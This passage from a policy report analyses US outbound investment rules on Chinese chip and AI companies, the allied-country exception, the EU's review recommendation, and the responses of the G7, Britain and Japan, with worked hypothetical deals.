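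The Treasury can exempt a deal in the national interest, but it expected to do so only in exceptional circumstances and never retroactively. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the deal or an inflation-adjusted sum, which was $368,136 when the Treasury issued the rule, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the Treasury can force the sale of a prohibited investment.

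In October 2026 the Treasury announced its first penalty under the programme. It fined an American firm, Amidi, $200,000 for not reporting that a foreign entity it controlled had invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Chinese AI company. The fine was more than double the investment, although the deal would apparently have been legal if Amidi had reported it.

### A European fund and a Beijing chip designer

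Suppose a French firm manages a venture fund, organised in Luxembourg, that has raised $200 million to invest in Asian technology, including Chinese chips. In 2025 an American university endowment committed $20 million as a limited partner. One of the firm's managers is an American citizen who lives in Paris, owns a fifth of the firm and sits on the committee that approves investments. The fund now wants to invest $10 million in a chip design company in Beijing.

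The fund is not a US person, and it has no American parent, because its general partner and adviser is a French firm. (If a Californian firm advised the fund, that firm would have to block a prohibited deal or report a notifiable one.) The remaining duties depend on what the Beijing company designs.

| | Ordinary phone chips | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The fund and its French managers | No duty | No duty |
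| The American manager | No duty | Must recuse |
| The endowment, with no promise from the fund | Must notify the Treasury within 30 days after the fund's purchase | Breaks the rule when the fund completes the purchase |
| The endowment, with a promise covering both kinds of deal | No duty, and its money stays out | No duty, and its money stays out |

The endowment knew when it joined that the fund would probably invest in Chinese chip companies, so it needed a promise from the fund before it invested, since a later one doesn't count. An endowment without that promise can break the law through a purchase it had no vote on. This endowment would have no duty if it had committed only $2 million or had made its binding commitment in 2024.

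The Beijing company still gets its $10 million and a European backer. The other limited partners can cover the $1 million that would have been the endowment's share, and the American manager leaves the room while the French managers vote. The company does lose whatever contacts and advice the American would have provided, which may matter a good deal if the know-how argument is right.

The fund might still decide against the deal. It may not want to keep separate accounts for investors who join each purchase and those who do not, or to exclude a senior partner from important decisions. It might then promise every American investor that it will avoid Chinese chips altogether. The rule would thus deter a European fund that it does not bind, through private contracts and without any European law.

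### The exception in section 850.501(g)

One provision of the rule, section 850.501(g), is meant to reward allies. It lets the Treasury Secretary designate a country after considering whether it is addressing risks from outbound investment "substantially similar" to those in Biden's order. The Secretary must also decide which types of deal the country's own measures are likely to handle adequately. An American may then make a deal of that type with or involving someone from that country, without the usual ban or reporting requirement. The Secretary can withdraw a designation at any time.

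If the Treasury designated France and covered this type of deal, the endowment and the American manager in the example might both be free to take part. The exception applies only to Americans, and French investors gain nothing directly from it because the rule never bound them.

On 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office, the Treasury published a list of what the Secretary would consider. According to US Treasury's *Factors Related to a Designation Under 31 CFR § 850.501(g)* (2025), these include the extent to which the country:

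- (a) has the legal power to ban, require notice of or otherwise regulate outbound investment in sensitive technologies, and uses it;
- (b) can control exports of those technologies to foreigners anywhere, and does so;
- (c) can regulate investments involving people and companies in its territory on national security grounds, and does so;
- (d) finds out who ultimately owns and controls the parties to a deal, and analyses the security risk;
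- (e) monitors and enforces compliance with all these powers;
- (f) looks for deals that the parties failed to report;
- (g) has an arrangement with the US government for protecting sensitive information about foreign investment;
- (h) can share information that matters for analysing the security risk of a deal;
- (i) can give the US government information about deals by people under its jurisdiction, or by people there who would otherwise be subject to the American rule.

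Item (j) lets the Secretary consider anything else that seems appropriate.

Only item (a) is specifically about outbound investment. The list gives no weights or minimum scores, so a government cannot tell which laws would be enough. The information-sharing items could also be politically awkward, since a parliament would have to let officials give the US government details of its citizens' investments.

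The US Treasury's programme page listed no designated countries in late November 2026, nearly 23 months after the rule took effect. The rule requires the Treasury to announce any designation publicly, so it had very probably made none.

### Is the reward big enough?

The exception's design probably limits its value to an ally that bans exactly the same deals as the American rule. A fund there already could not buy a Beijing AI chip designer, so freeing its American partners from the US ban would not permit any extra deals. The gain would be relief from complying with two sets of rules.

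The exception is worth far more to an ally whose rules are looser than the US ones, because Americans could then make deals through its funds that they could not make from the United States. But the Treasury has the least reason to designate such a country, so an ally that tightens its rules to qualify also makes the exception less valuable to itself. Some commenters on the draft rule had warned that the exception could give foreign competitors an unfair advantage unless the foreign programme was equally strict.

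The Treasury's cost estimates give a rough idea of what the relief is worth. Its high estimate was 100 hours of work per deal at $290 an hour, or $29,000. If an ally's designation spared Americans that cost on 100 deals a year, a generous assumption, they would save $2.9 million a year. The Treasury expected to spend between $4 million and $8 million setting up the computer systems for its own programme, and another $2 million to $3 million a year maintaining them. An ally would have to pay for similar systems and bear the cost of restricting its own investors, while much of the saving would go to Americans.

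These figures leave out some benefits. Funds in a designated country might find it easier to raise money from American pension funds and to hire Americans, who would no longer have to recuse themselves. This might matter to a country with many such funds. But one commenter told the Treasury that the exception would affect too few businesses in any country to give its government an incentive. The commenter added that if export controls count towards designation, a country might be designated without screening outbound investment at all. The Treasury answered only that it did not expect foreign programmes to be identical to its own and wanted flexibility.

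The exception might still influence the details of a law that a government already wants to pass. Officials drafting the law could copy American definitions or add powers to share information in the hope that their country will be designated. No country has been designated so far, but this doesn't prove that the incentive failed, since a country with no comparable law could hardly expect designation.

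Washington also has stronger means of persuasion. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (October 2026) predicts that the administration will use clauses in trade deals to press trading partners to align their investment screening. One reason is concern that the rules make Americans a liability to the foreign companies that employ them. This pressure would be less necessary if the exception were a strong enough incentive.

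### About 100 notifications in 21 months

The US Treasury published the first official figure on use of the programme in October 2026. *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), its proposal for the replacement rule, reports that it received approximately 100 notifications of chip and AI investments in about 21 months, or around 57 a year. The filers included venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individual investors.

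Before the rule took effect, the Treasury used PitchBook data to estimate how many deals it might affect. About 180 American investors had made about 318 investments in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology over roughly three years from 2021 to 2023, an average of 106 a year. The Treasury considered that average a lower bound and tripled it to 318 a year for its cost estimates. Over 21 months, these rates would produce about 186 and 557 deals, so the 100 notifications equal 54 percent of the lower figure and 18 percent of the higher.

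The two counts measure different things, so the shortfall doesn't show how many deals the rule deterred. The PitchBook figure includes deals that are now illegal, which nobody would notify, and deals with small AI companies that need no notice. One deal can also produce more than one notification, because two American investors in the same funding round may each have to file, and one investor may file twice, first for a convertible loan and again when it turns into shares. In addition, American investment in China had been falling for years before the rule.

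The number does show that the chilling effect was not total, since Americans kept investing in Chinese chip and AI companies after January 2025 and were willing to report it to the government.

The number of reported deals does not show how many deals investors avoided. A count of 100 could mean that investors planned 100 deals and completed them all, that they planned 200 and dropped half, or that they completed 200 and reported only half. Underreporting is plausible, because the Treasury says it has been closely monitoring investments that were potentially prohibited or went unreported, and it fined Amidi for failing to report.

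The Treasury expected investors to abandon lawful deals only "in a very small number of cases". It reasoned that these investors would lose little, since anyone who expected a much better return from a Chinese deal would pay for the extra checks. This reasoning is sound if only the cost of the checks deters investors, because $29,000 would hardly affect a $10 million investment. But it does not account for pressure from Congress and limited partners, or for investors' fear of misjudging what a Chinese company does.

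Separate monthly counts for chips and AI, with the value of each deal, would be more useful because they could be compared with American investment in Chinese industries the rule does not cover. Under its own rule, the U.S. Department of the Treasury can publish anonymised data of this kind.

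## The European Union's review of outbound investment

The European Union has no law that would qualify its member states for the Treasury's exception for allies. Since 2023 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has instead been reviewing which sensitive technologies European companies and investors take abroad, and whether any of this is dangerous. It has not restricted any of these investments.

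### A strategy, then a white paper

The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published the European Economic Security Strategy on 20 June 2023, seven weeks before Biden signed the American order. The strategy dealt mostly with supply chains, infrastructure and economic coercion, but it also identified investment abroad as one way European technology could leak. In July the Commission set up an expert group of national officials who work on export controls, inbound screening, trade and foreign affairs.

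Observers had expected a concrete measure to follow, according to the law firm Linklaters' *The long and complex road to EU outbound investment screening*. But on 12 January 2024, Table.Media's *EU Commission plans no law on outbound investment screening* (2024) reported that the Commission would probably issue only a non-binding paper. The European Commission's *White Paper on Outbound Investments* (2024), published on 24 January, proposed gathering more information. The European Policy Centre's *Sharpening Europe's economic security tools* later criticised the 2023 strategy for having been "short on actual tools ready to go".

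The white paper bases its case for concern on gaps in export controls and in the screening of foreign investment. EU law restricts exports of dual-use items (goods, software and technology with civilian and military uses), but know-how can also leave through a new factory or a joint venture. And a government that blocks a risky foreign investor from buying a local chip company may achieve little if the company then forms a venture with that investor abroad and shares its technology there.

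The Commission had very little data on how often either happens. Using PitchBook, it counted about 12,800 mergers and acquisitions by EU companies outside the EU between 2013 and 2022, worth roughly €1.4 trillion, and 26,000 venture capital deals. The United States and Britain accounted for at least half the deals and about 70 percent of the capital. The remaining 30 percent or so went to China and all other countries combined.

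The white paper puts the total value of the venture deals at €408 million. This is probably a misprint, since the average deal would then be worth less than €16,000. If the Commission meant €408 billion, the average would be a more believable €15.7 million. Like CSET's figure for American investors, the total includes the full value of every round that an EU investor joined.

Official statistics were no better for this purpose. They classify companies by established industries, so they can't pick out investments in AI or advanced chips. The Commission did find some national schemes that record or control part of what it wanted to know:

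- Spain keeps records of investments abroad for statistical purposes, under royal decrees that go back to 1986 and that it last updated in July 2023.
- Austria and Germany have official guarantee schemes for investments abroad, which may hold useful information. The bank OeKB runs the Austrian scheme for the finance ministry, and the accounting firm PwC runs the German one for the economy ministry.
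- Italy can screen a few types of outbound investment under its "Golden Power" law of 2012, which makes it the only one of the four with a control rather than a source of data.

None of the 27 governments systematically reviewed outbound investments for security risks, and several acknowledged that they might be missing some as a result.

The Commission then consulted the public until April 2024 and later wrote that respondents agreed on the need to assess the risks. Agence Europe's *Private sector united against controls on outward investments*, however, found about 15 business associations, from Finland to France, unanimously against monitoring. The two accounts may both be right, since business associations were not the only respondents and a company can accept that the risks deserve study without wanting the paperwork of monitoring. Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU Commission urges member states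 to review outbound investments* describes the replies as mixed but supportive overall.

### What the Commission asked governments to do

The European Commission made the request to governments in *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63 of 15 January 2025 on reviewing outbound investments* (2025), about six months later than planned in the white paper. The recommendation covers the same three technologies as the American rule, which had taken effect 13 days earlier, but otherwise differs from it considerably.

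| | American rule | EU Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, US entities, and anyone in the United States | People and organisations resident or established in the EU |
| Destination | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Any country outside the EU |
| Chips | Design, manufacturing, packaging and tools | The same, plus materials such as wafers, rare gases and speciality chemicals |
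| AI | AI for certain uses, or any model trained with more than 10²³ operations | Generative AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, trained largely on biological data, or designed for biotechnology, space or defence |
| Period | Deals completed from 2 January 2025 | Deals since 1 January 2021, and earlier ones that cause particular concern |
| Effect on investors | Bans, duties to notify, and penalties | None directly |

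The Recommendation covers acquisitions that give the investor a real say in running a company, as well as mergers, joint ventures and new subsidiaries. It also covers transfers of assets, including intellectual property and know-how, if they form an identifiable part of a business. The EU is therefore examining transfers of know-how more directly than the United States is.

The review covers venture capital that comes with benefits such as management help or introductions, if the investor has expertise in one of the three technologies or has previously backed companies working on them. It does not cover non-controlling investments made only for a financial return.

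In the earlier example, a French firm's Luxembourg fund wants to buy into a Beijing chip designer. The deal would probably fall within the review if the firm had backed chip companies before and planned to advise this one. This would be true whether the company designed advanced AI chips or ordinary phone chips. A German pension fund that put money into the Luxembourg fund purely for the return would fall outside the review. French officials might ask the firm about the size of the stake, its voting rights, the technology involved, and any related research contracts or staff moves, but the Recommendation would give them no power to stop the deal.

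Governments are supposed to assess the risks deal by deal, starting with those that could do the most harm. They should consider how mature the technology is, whether the destination country already has it, who else is in the supply chain, and whether the country has a history of acquiring technology in worrying ways. These factors help them judge whether European investment speeds up the development of technologies that another country could use to overtake the EU in security or to threaten international peace. This is a harder test than the American one, under which a company's chips or models can trigger a ban whether or not the deal would speed up development.

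The Commission names no country as a target, although governments may focus on those they consider riskiest. It suggests looking at a country's past behaviour, including violations of the UN Charter, a criterion that points to Russia at least as clearly as to China.

The request is narrower than the one in the white paper, which also covered biotechnology and proposed looking back to 2019. The white paper also suggested optional monitoring of research partnerships and of specialists who move abroad, but the Recommendation includes these only where they are part of an investment. Governments got about 17 months to produce full reports, instead of 12.

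### Who could make it binding

A recommendation is not binding under the EU treaties. This one is addressed to governments rather than investors, and it lets them decide whether companies must supply information or may volunteer it. The law firm Sidley pointed out that most member states had no system for collecting such information, so it was unclear how the review would work. A government that wanted to compel answers would generally need a basis in its own law.

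Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) attributes the slow progress to member states having most of the control over investment policy. This fairly describes who decides on individual deals, but the treaties divide the powers in a more complicated way. Foreign direct investment, in which the investor gains a lasting role in running a business, has been part of the EU's common commercial policy since 2009. Only the EU can legislate on that policy, unless it authorises member states to do so. In a 2017 opinion on a trade agreement with Singapore, the EU's Court of Justice held that this exclusive power does not extend to other kinds of investment, such as small stakes bought for a return. National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

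The EU can write a common framework while national governments judge what endangers their security. Inbound screening already works this way. The inbound regulation of June 2026 is binding, and the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament legislative resolution* (2026) cites the treaty articles on commercial policy and the internal market as the regulation's legal basis. Dechert notes that member states still make the final decision on each investment, and thinks an outbound law might look similar, with an EU list of sensitive activities and considerable discretion for governments.

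An outbound ban would face a further legal obstacle that applies only in part to inbound screening. The EU treaties protect capital movements between the EU and the rest of the world as well as within the EU. Governments can restrict these movements for reasons of public security, but an EU measure that is a step backwards in liberalising them needs the member states' unanimous agreement. Lawyers could dispute whether an outbound ban would be such a step, but if it were, a single government could veto it. A duty to report investments would be easier to defend because it would not stop any capital from moving.

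Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Lays Out Economic Security Plans, with Mind on China* reported in January 2024 that EU members guard their power to decide on export and investment controls. It quoted one comment calling the plans "a hot potato that could take some time to go forward".

### What the review has produced

Dechert reports that member states submitted interim reports in July 2025, but it does not name the governments that replied or say what they found. That autumn the Commission still described the review as ongoing, according to *EU FDI screening adapts to evolving geopolitical risks* by the law firm A&O Shearman.

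The full reports were due on 30 June 2026. It is not publicly clear which governments met the deadline, whether they identified any dangerous investments, or how the Commission assessed the results. The Recommendation asks governments to report to the Commission and to each other, and to classify sensitive information where necessary, but it does not require anyone to publish the findings. Governments may therefore have identified dangerous investments without disclosing them, and it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the exercise worked.

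The white paper had scheduled a decision on new policy for autumn 2025. On 3 December 2025, the European Commission instead published a broad plan, *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025). The plan lists the outbound Recommendation among the Commission's existing tools and sets out twelve new measures, including restrictions on high-risk suppliers to critical infrastructure and a pilot scheme to spot start-ups at risk of hostile foreign takeovers. None of the new measures would ban outbound investments or require investors to report them.

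Announcing an outbound measure at that point would have been odd, since the full reports were nearly seven months away. But the rest of the plan was fairly bold. The Commission wrote that Europe would increasingly have to accept economic costs for security, and it described its new approach as a move from reacting to acting first. An outbound rule would have suited that approach, and the Commission could at least have promised one if the reports justified it.

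The EU's later announcements have been about subjects other than outbound investment. In June 2026, when the EU adopted the inbound regulation, the *Joint statement by the European Parliament and the Commission* (2026) promised further action on foreign investment. The only initiative it mentioned was a set of conditions for investors entering strategic European industries.

The Commission was also due to announce a trade package on China on 9 December 2026, just over five months after the deadline for the full reports. Euronews' *'Kill switch', diversification, connected cars* (2026), a preview published the day before, named four measures: a "kill switch" against economic coercion, a fast-track tool for diversifying supplies, security rules for connected cars, and faster trade defence. None of them deals with outbound investment. The preview may have left things out, but an outbound rule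 aimed at China would have been one of the most newsworthy parts of the package.

### Did the EU follow the United States?

A week after the Recommendation came out, the law firm Freshfields published a note titled *EU to follow suit* (2025). The title implies that the EU was moving towards a regime like the American one, and that the United States had led the way. The evidence that the United States led the way is mixed.

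Biden's order can't have put outbound investment on the European agenda, because the EU's strategy came before it and the Commission had begun discussing the subject with national authorities in the spring of 2023. The American debate that preceded the order may well have done so, though the timing alone does not settle the question. That debate was already about two years old by the spring of 2023, and G7 leaders had discussed outbound investment a month before the EU strategy appeared.

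The Recommendation's release within two weeks of the American rule taking effect is not very revealing either, because the Commission had meant to publish it in summer 2024, before the Treasury had finished its rule. The American list of factors for exempting an ally's deals appeared two days after the Recommendation, so the Commission could not have drafted the Recommendation to meet those factors.

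The choice of technologies is better evidence of American influence. In October 2023 the Commission had named four areas as the most sensitive: advanced chips, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. The white paper kept all four, but the Recommendation dropped biotechnology, leaving the same three that the American rules cover. A&O Shearman's *European Commission urges member states to review outbound investments* says this appears to mirror the American scope. The Commission said it had considered its expert group's work, the consultation replies and the burden on governments and businesses. Both explanations could be true, since copying the American list would also have simplified compliance for companies subject to both sets of rules. The Recommendation still covers some AI systems trained on biological data or designed for use in biotechnology.

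American influence is clearest in the wording of the white paper, which defines the relevant venture capital by "certain intangible benefits" that come with the money. It lists these benefits in the same order as Biden's executive order and in almost the same words, leaving out only the first American item, a company's enhanced standing. The Recommendation keeps this definition. The Commission also cites the executive order in a footnote to the white paper as an example of a framework under development. It seems very likely that the Commission consulted the American text when drafting its definition.

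The AI definition, by contrast, appears to come from the EU's own AI Act of 2024. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations matches the one for the American ban, but the Act had already used that number to identify general-purpose models that might pose systemic risks. The Recommendation's description of an AI system is also taken nearly word for word from the Act.

The United States and the EU both say they want to keep their investors from strengthening foreign armed forces and intelligence services. But the American order is about China, whereas Reuters' *EU seeks tech investment review to guard economic security* (2025) traces the EU's plans to the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, attacks on infrastructure and rising geopolitical tension. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Commission's New Outbound Investment Recommendation* nevertheless presents the Recommendation as aligned with the American programme.

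The EU and the United States differ most over how much a government needs to know before it acts. Washington imposed a ban even though its best-known figures could not show how much Americans had invested in Chinese AI. The Commission has insisted throughout on collecting its own evidence first. Its Recommendation left open whether any measures would be necessary and said that any measures should target risks the review had identified. When announcing it, trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said Europe needed "a deeper understanding of the potential risks" (European Interest, *Commission's Recommendation calls on Member States to review the outbound investments*). The announcement also said that the Commission looked forward to engaging further with allies on screening (republished by CDE Almería as *Commission calls on member states to review outbound investments*). The EU later promised to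 cooperate on outbound investment reviews in its August 2025 joint statement with the United States.

The American example probably influenced what the Commission chose to study and how it described venture capital. But it had not led the EU to impose any duty on investors by early December 2026, nearly two years after the American rule took effect.

### The case for a binding rule, and the case against

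Supporters of a binding rule can point to the gaps in existing controls that the white paper described. A common EU rule would be harder to avoid than national ones, because capital and companies move freely within the EU. If France alone restricted venture investments in Chinese chips, a French firm might be able to manage its next fund from another member state. An EU rule could also limit how much European money replaces withdrawn American investment, though that argument will appeal more to Washington than to a European government that doubts whether the American ban achieves much.

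Businesses worry about the burden of outbound screening, which Freshfields notes would come on top of merger control, inbound screening and the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. A company making a large acquisition may already have to deal with several authorities under those rules. Companies also have a commercial interest in keeping their options in China open, which is a reason to discount their opposition somewhat but not to dismiss it. The Commission itself describes outbound investment as a valuable and legitimate part of the economy and acknowledges that restrictions could hurt European businesses.

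There is also a good argument that the EU already has most of the powers it needs. Member states can require a licence even for an item that is on no control list, if they tell the exporter that it may be intended for certain military or other sensitive uses. The Commission wants governments to use these "catch-all" powers before anyone creates new ones. This argument is stronger in Europe than in the United States, because the European review is largely about companies taking their own technology abroad, which export controls can often restrict. It is as weak in Europe as in the United States when applied to venture capital.

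Member states' views are known mainly from the Commission's summaries. The states agreed that any action should be proportionate, targeted and enforceable, but these criteria are too general to show whether they would accept a ban.

The insistence on evidence is reasonable in principle. Most of the European investment in the Commission's figures went to the United States and Britain, and it would be a mistake to burden thousands of harmless deals to catch a few dangerous ones that may not exist. But the review may not be able to provide the evidence. Where replies are voluntary, a company that has shared sensitive technology in China has good reason not to disclose it. A government that cannot collect the data could then truthfully report that it had found no dangerous deals, and opponents could cite its report as a reason not to legislate.

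A rule that only required investors to report deals would avoid this problem. It would resemble the bill that the US Senate supported in 2023, and it would give the Commission the records of individual transactions that it says it lacks, without blocking any deals. But companies would still have to spend time and money on reporting, and the business associations that replied in 2024 already opposed monitoring of any kind.

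## How the G7, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan responded

A month before the EU published its 2023 strategy, it joined a G7 statement that mentioned outbound investment. The G7's members are the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, and the EU also takes part in its summits.

### What the G7 leaders wrote

At Hiroshima on 20 May 2023, the G7 leaders recognised that measures against the risks of outbound investment "could be important" to complement controls on exports and inbound investment (G7, 2023). They also said they shared an interest in keeping "our companies' capital, expertise, and knowledge" from advancing a narrow set of technologies with military and intelligence uses. They thereby accepted the American argument that investors bring expertise as well as money.

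They did not commit to adopting outbound investment rules like America's. Any action was to suit "the circumstances of each country", and the firmest promise was to "seek to align our approaches where feasible", so a government could have kept its word without acting.

The statement came less than twelve weeks before Biden signed his order, and Washington may have wanted it as preparation. The White House described the outcome in firmer terms than the leaders had used. According to the broadcaster VOA, national security adviser Jake Sullivan told reporters in Hiroshima that the group's tools would include "export controls and outbound investment measures". Brunswick Group's *G7 2023* (2023), a consultancy's note on the summit, suggests that the text was softer because Japan, the host, opposed some outbound capital rules and wanted to remain a bridge to Beijing on economic matters.

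| Summit | On outbound investment | What leaders promised |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, May 2023 | Measures "could be important" | To share lessons, align approaches where feasible and explain the goals to companies |
| Apulia, June 2024 | Measures "could be important" | To keep talking to companies about "common and urgent goals" |
| Kananaskis, June 2025 | No mention in the chair's summary | – |
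| Evian, June 2026 | No mention in the leaders' economic statement | To keep exchanging views on supply chains and the risk of "technology leakage" |

At Apulia in Italy, the G7 (2024) leaders repeated the Hiroshima sentence almost word for word. They added that the goals were urgent, but in the passage on outbound investment they dropped the promise to align their approaches. Dropping it made the text slightly weaker, because that promise was the only part that involved other governments.

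The Apulia sentence contains no new step, although it appears in a list introduced with the words "Today we are taking the following steps". The neighbouring items are firmer. Leaders said they would work to make their inbound screening effective and would promote new export controls where necessary. The European Policy Centre's *The Apulia G7 Summit* counts outbound investment among the areas where leaders committed to enhanced collaboration, which is a generous reading. It also reports that the United States and Italy had disagreed before the summit about how much room to give economic security.

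The subject then disappeared from the main economic texts. The G7 (2025) chair's summary from Kananaskis, Canada, covers critical minerals, overcapacity and unfair trade practices. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) mentions technology leakage but no investment controls. South Korea supported the statement as a partner country.

These omissions don't prove that any government changed its mind. The Kananaskis summary is a short account by the Canadian hosts, and leaders there agreed on separate statements about narrower subjects. At Evian they had a disrupted energy market and large trade imbalances to discuss. But the American rule had been in force since January 2025, so a stronger commitment from its partners would have helped Washington most at this point, and neither text contains one.

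### Two test cases

National laws matter more than these statements, and two hypothetical deals help compare them. In the first, a local venture fund pays $10 million for 10% of a Beijing company that designs advanced AI chips but does no business outside China. In the second, a local chipmaker wants to build a fairly advanced plant in China using its own technology. An American could not legally make the first investment.

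| | Fund buys a tenth of the chip designer | Chipmaker builds the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | No power to intervene in an ordinary case | Ministers can review a transfer of control over British technology; export controls may also apply |
| Japan | At most a report afterwards | Export controls, plus advance reports for some manufacturing technologies |
| South Korea | A routine foreign-exchange report | Government approval or a report in advance if the plant uses "national core technology" |
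| Taiwan | Government approval | Government approval, with limits on how advanced the plant can be |

Only Taiwan would have to approve the fund's investment, and its approval system is about thirty years older than Biden's order. South Korea's review of core technology also began well before the order.

### Britain

On 8 June 2023, Biden and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the Atlantic Declaration, a plan for economic cooperation. It set a shared objective of preventing their companies' capital and expertise from advancing the military and intelligence capabilities of "countries of concern". This wording is close to the Hiroshima statement's. A short UK Government paper that followed, *Addressing the national security risks posed by certain types of outbound investment* (2023), contained no commitment to restrictions. It gave the Department for Business and Trade the job of talking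 to companies and investors and gathering evidence about the risk.

Ten months later, in April 2024, the government was still only studying the matter. In a statement to Parliament, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, accepted that a small number of investments abroad might strengthen the armed forces of countries of concern. But he said the available data were "extremely limited", so evidence of the risk in Britain was "scarce". The government promised to spend the next 12 months assessing the risk with allies and businesses (UK Government, 2024). The UK Government's *Deputy Prime Minister to boost economic defences against threats* announced a review team to do this and to consider whether ministers needed more powers.

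This is the clearest official reason any of the four governments has given for not following Washington, and it is much the same as the European Commission's. Both are better arguments against banning investments than against requiring investors to report them.

Dowden also promised guidance on a power Britain already had. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, lets ministers "call in" an acquisition for review and then attach conditions to it, unwind it or block it. Parliament passed it mainly to deal with foreigners buying British companies, but it can also apply when a British company invests abroad. The UK Government's *How the National Security and Investment Act could affect people or acquisitions*, which officials updated in May 2024, sets out two requirements for buying into a foreign company:

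- **A link to Britain.** The foreign company must carry on activities in Britain or supply goods or services to people there.
- **Enough control.** The buyer's stake or voting rights must pass 25, 50 or 75 percent, or the buyer must gain voting rights that can pass or block resolutions, or material influence over the company's policy. A right to appoint board members may be enough.

The hypothetical fund's investment fails the first requirement because the Beijing company does no business in Britain. Under the guidance, British investors alone are not a sufficient link, so the fund could buy the whole company without triggering the Act. If the company sold chips to British customers, whether the Act applied would depend on the fund's control over the company. A 10% stake with no special rights would still fall outside the Act, but one with a board seat that let the fund influence strategy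 could fall within it. Ministers would then have to reasonably suspect a risk to national security before calling in the deal.

The Act is better suited to technology. It covers intellectual property used in connection with activities in Britain, so a transfer of control over British chip designs can trigger a review even if the foreign partner has no presence there. One example in the guidance is a joint venture in which a British company shares sensitive intellectual property and expertise with a foreign one. Notifying the government of such a deal is voluntary, but ministers can call it in for review. In July 2022 they used the power over intellectual property to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

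The guidance therefore gave investors information but no new duties. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Government Publishes Updated Guidance* (2024) likewise describes the new paragraph on outward investment as a clarification of the existing position. The guidance might still have some signalling effect on a company that had never thought the Act applied to its foreign ventures, but a venture fund that read it closely would have been reassured.

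Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024 and left the question undecided. In December a member of Parliament asked what progress ministers had made on an "outbound investment mechanism", which the 2023 paper had not promised. The trade minister replied in *Trade Agreements* (Thomas, 2024) that the department was keeping the risk under review, and pointed to the May guidance. Another answer, the Department for Business and Trade's *Overseas Investment*, repeated the shared objective from the Atlantic Declaration and said officials continued to discuss the risks with the US government. The two governments later agreed in a trade deal to "cooperate on the effective use of investment security measures", as quoted in Linklaters' *Reforms to the UK's investment screening are on the horizon*.

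Dowden's twelve months ended in April 2025. The government does not appear to have published the resulting assessment, and it has introduced no outbound rule. In November 2025, a parliamentary committee proposed an Economic Security Bill. According to a summary of the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2026), the government rejected the proposal, preferring to rely on existing laws. The committee warned that Britain might become "the weak link in Western economic security defences", though it was referring to economic security in general.

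In March 2026, the UK Government announced other changes to its screening rules in *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*. It would remove "off-the-shelf" AI from the areas where investors must notify the government, and add water companies. BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026) reported in September that the Act's legal framework had not changed since Parliament passed it, although changes were due.

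One proposal could eventually restrict British investment in China. In April 2026 the UK Government's *Call for input on potential powers to protect the UK* (2026) asked whether ministers should be able to retaliate when another state uses economic pressure to change British policy. The possible measures include restrictions on investment "to or from the pressuring state". For example, if China held up British exports at its ports to make London drop a sanction, ministers might suspend British investment in a Chinese industry until the ports reopened. Such measures are intended to be temporary and a last resort. The American programme is meant to stop funds from backing Chinese military chip designers, but the British power could do so only in response to economic pressure.

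The American and British leaders announced the objective together, which shows American influence on the British agenda. But Britain has placed no new obligations on its investors.

### Japan

Japan regulates both inbound and outbound investment under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The government controlled Japanese companies' investment abroad for much of the postwar period, but had removed most of these controls by 1998. Investors now usually report a direct investment only after making it, and small investments need no report. But in a few industries, investors must notify the finance ministry in advance, and the ministry can ask or order them to change or stop the deal. These industries include weapons, narcotics, fishing and leather goods, but not chips, AI or quantum computers.

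The same law also allows the government to require permission for capital flows when it imposes sanctions. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Japan used this power to stop new direct investment in Russia. Japan therefore already has a legal way to restrict investment in a particular country. Applying it to investment in some Chinese technology companies might need new regulations, but the main obstacle is probably political, since the decision would be much more contentious than the one on Russia.

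Japan has tightened its rules since August 2023, mostly to protect technology. Since the end of 2024, companies have had to tell the trade ministry before transferring certain manufacturing technologies abroad, such as those for ceramic capacitors and carbon fibre. Officials can then discuss the risks with the company and, if necessary, require an export licence. This would apply to some Japanese factories in China, but not to a Tokyo fund that buys shares in a Chinese company and advises it on hiring.

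The bigger reform came on 29 May 2026, when parliament amended the foreign exchange law itself. Walters, in *US-Japan Cooperation in a Changing Investment Environment*, a report for the Hudson Institute, describes the changes, and all of them concern money coming into Japan:

- The government can review the purchase of more than half the votes in a foreign holding company that has investments in sensitive Japanese industries.
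- It can review people in Japan who invest on behalf of a foreigner.
- Foreign investors can offer to limit their own role in a Japanese company, so that a risky deal can go ahead.
- Officials can seek information about foreign investments outside the sensitive industries if international events make them a security concern.
- The two ministries that run the reviews must consult the prime minister, the foreign minister and other relevant agencies.

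Walters writes that Japan wants its system to be more like CFIUS, which screens inbound investment. By 2026, when Japan was revising its law, the American outbound programme was also available to copy. Biden had issued his order nearly three years earlier, and Congress had put the programme into statute about five months earlier. Parliament could have added a rule for Japanese investors to the law it was revising, which is fairly good evidence that Japan chose not to restrict outbound investment.

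The Japanese government has given no public explanation comparable to Dowden's. One likely reason is Japan's wish in 2023 to remain a bridge to Beijing, and the risk of retaliation has since grown. In April 2026, China's State Council, its cabinet, issued regulations against foreign laws that apply improperly outside their own countries. Walters warns that Beijing could use them to fine organisations in China that obey foreign investment screening rules, seize their property or bar them from doing business. A Japanese manufacturer with a large Chinese subsidiary has more to lose from this than an American venture fund that has already separated from its Chinese arm.

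US policy has also become harder to interpret. In May 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a joint board to discuss investment. Walters takes this as a sign that the United States welcomes new Chinese investment, and expects Tokyo to ask what standard Washington now applies. The board concerns a different kind of investment from the outbound rules, but an ally deciding whether to offend China would probably notice both.

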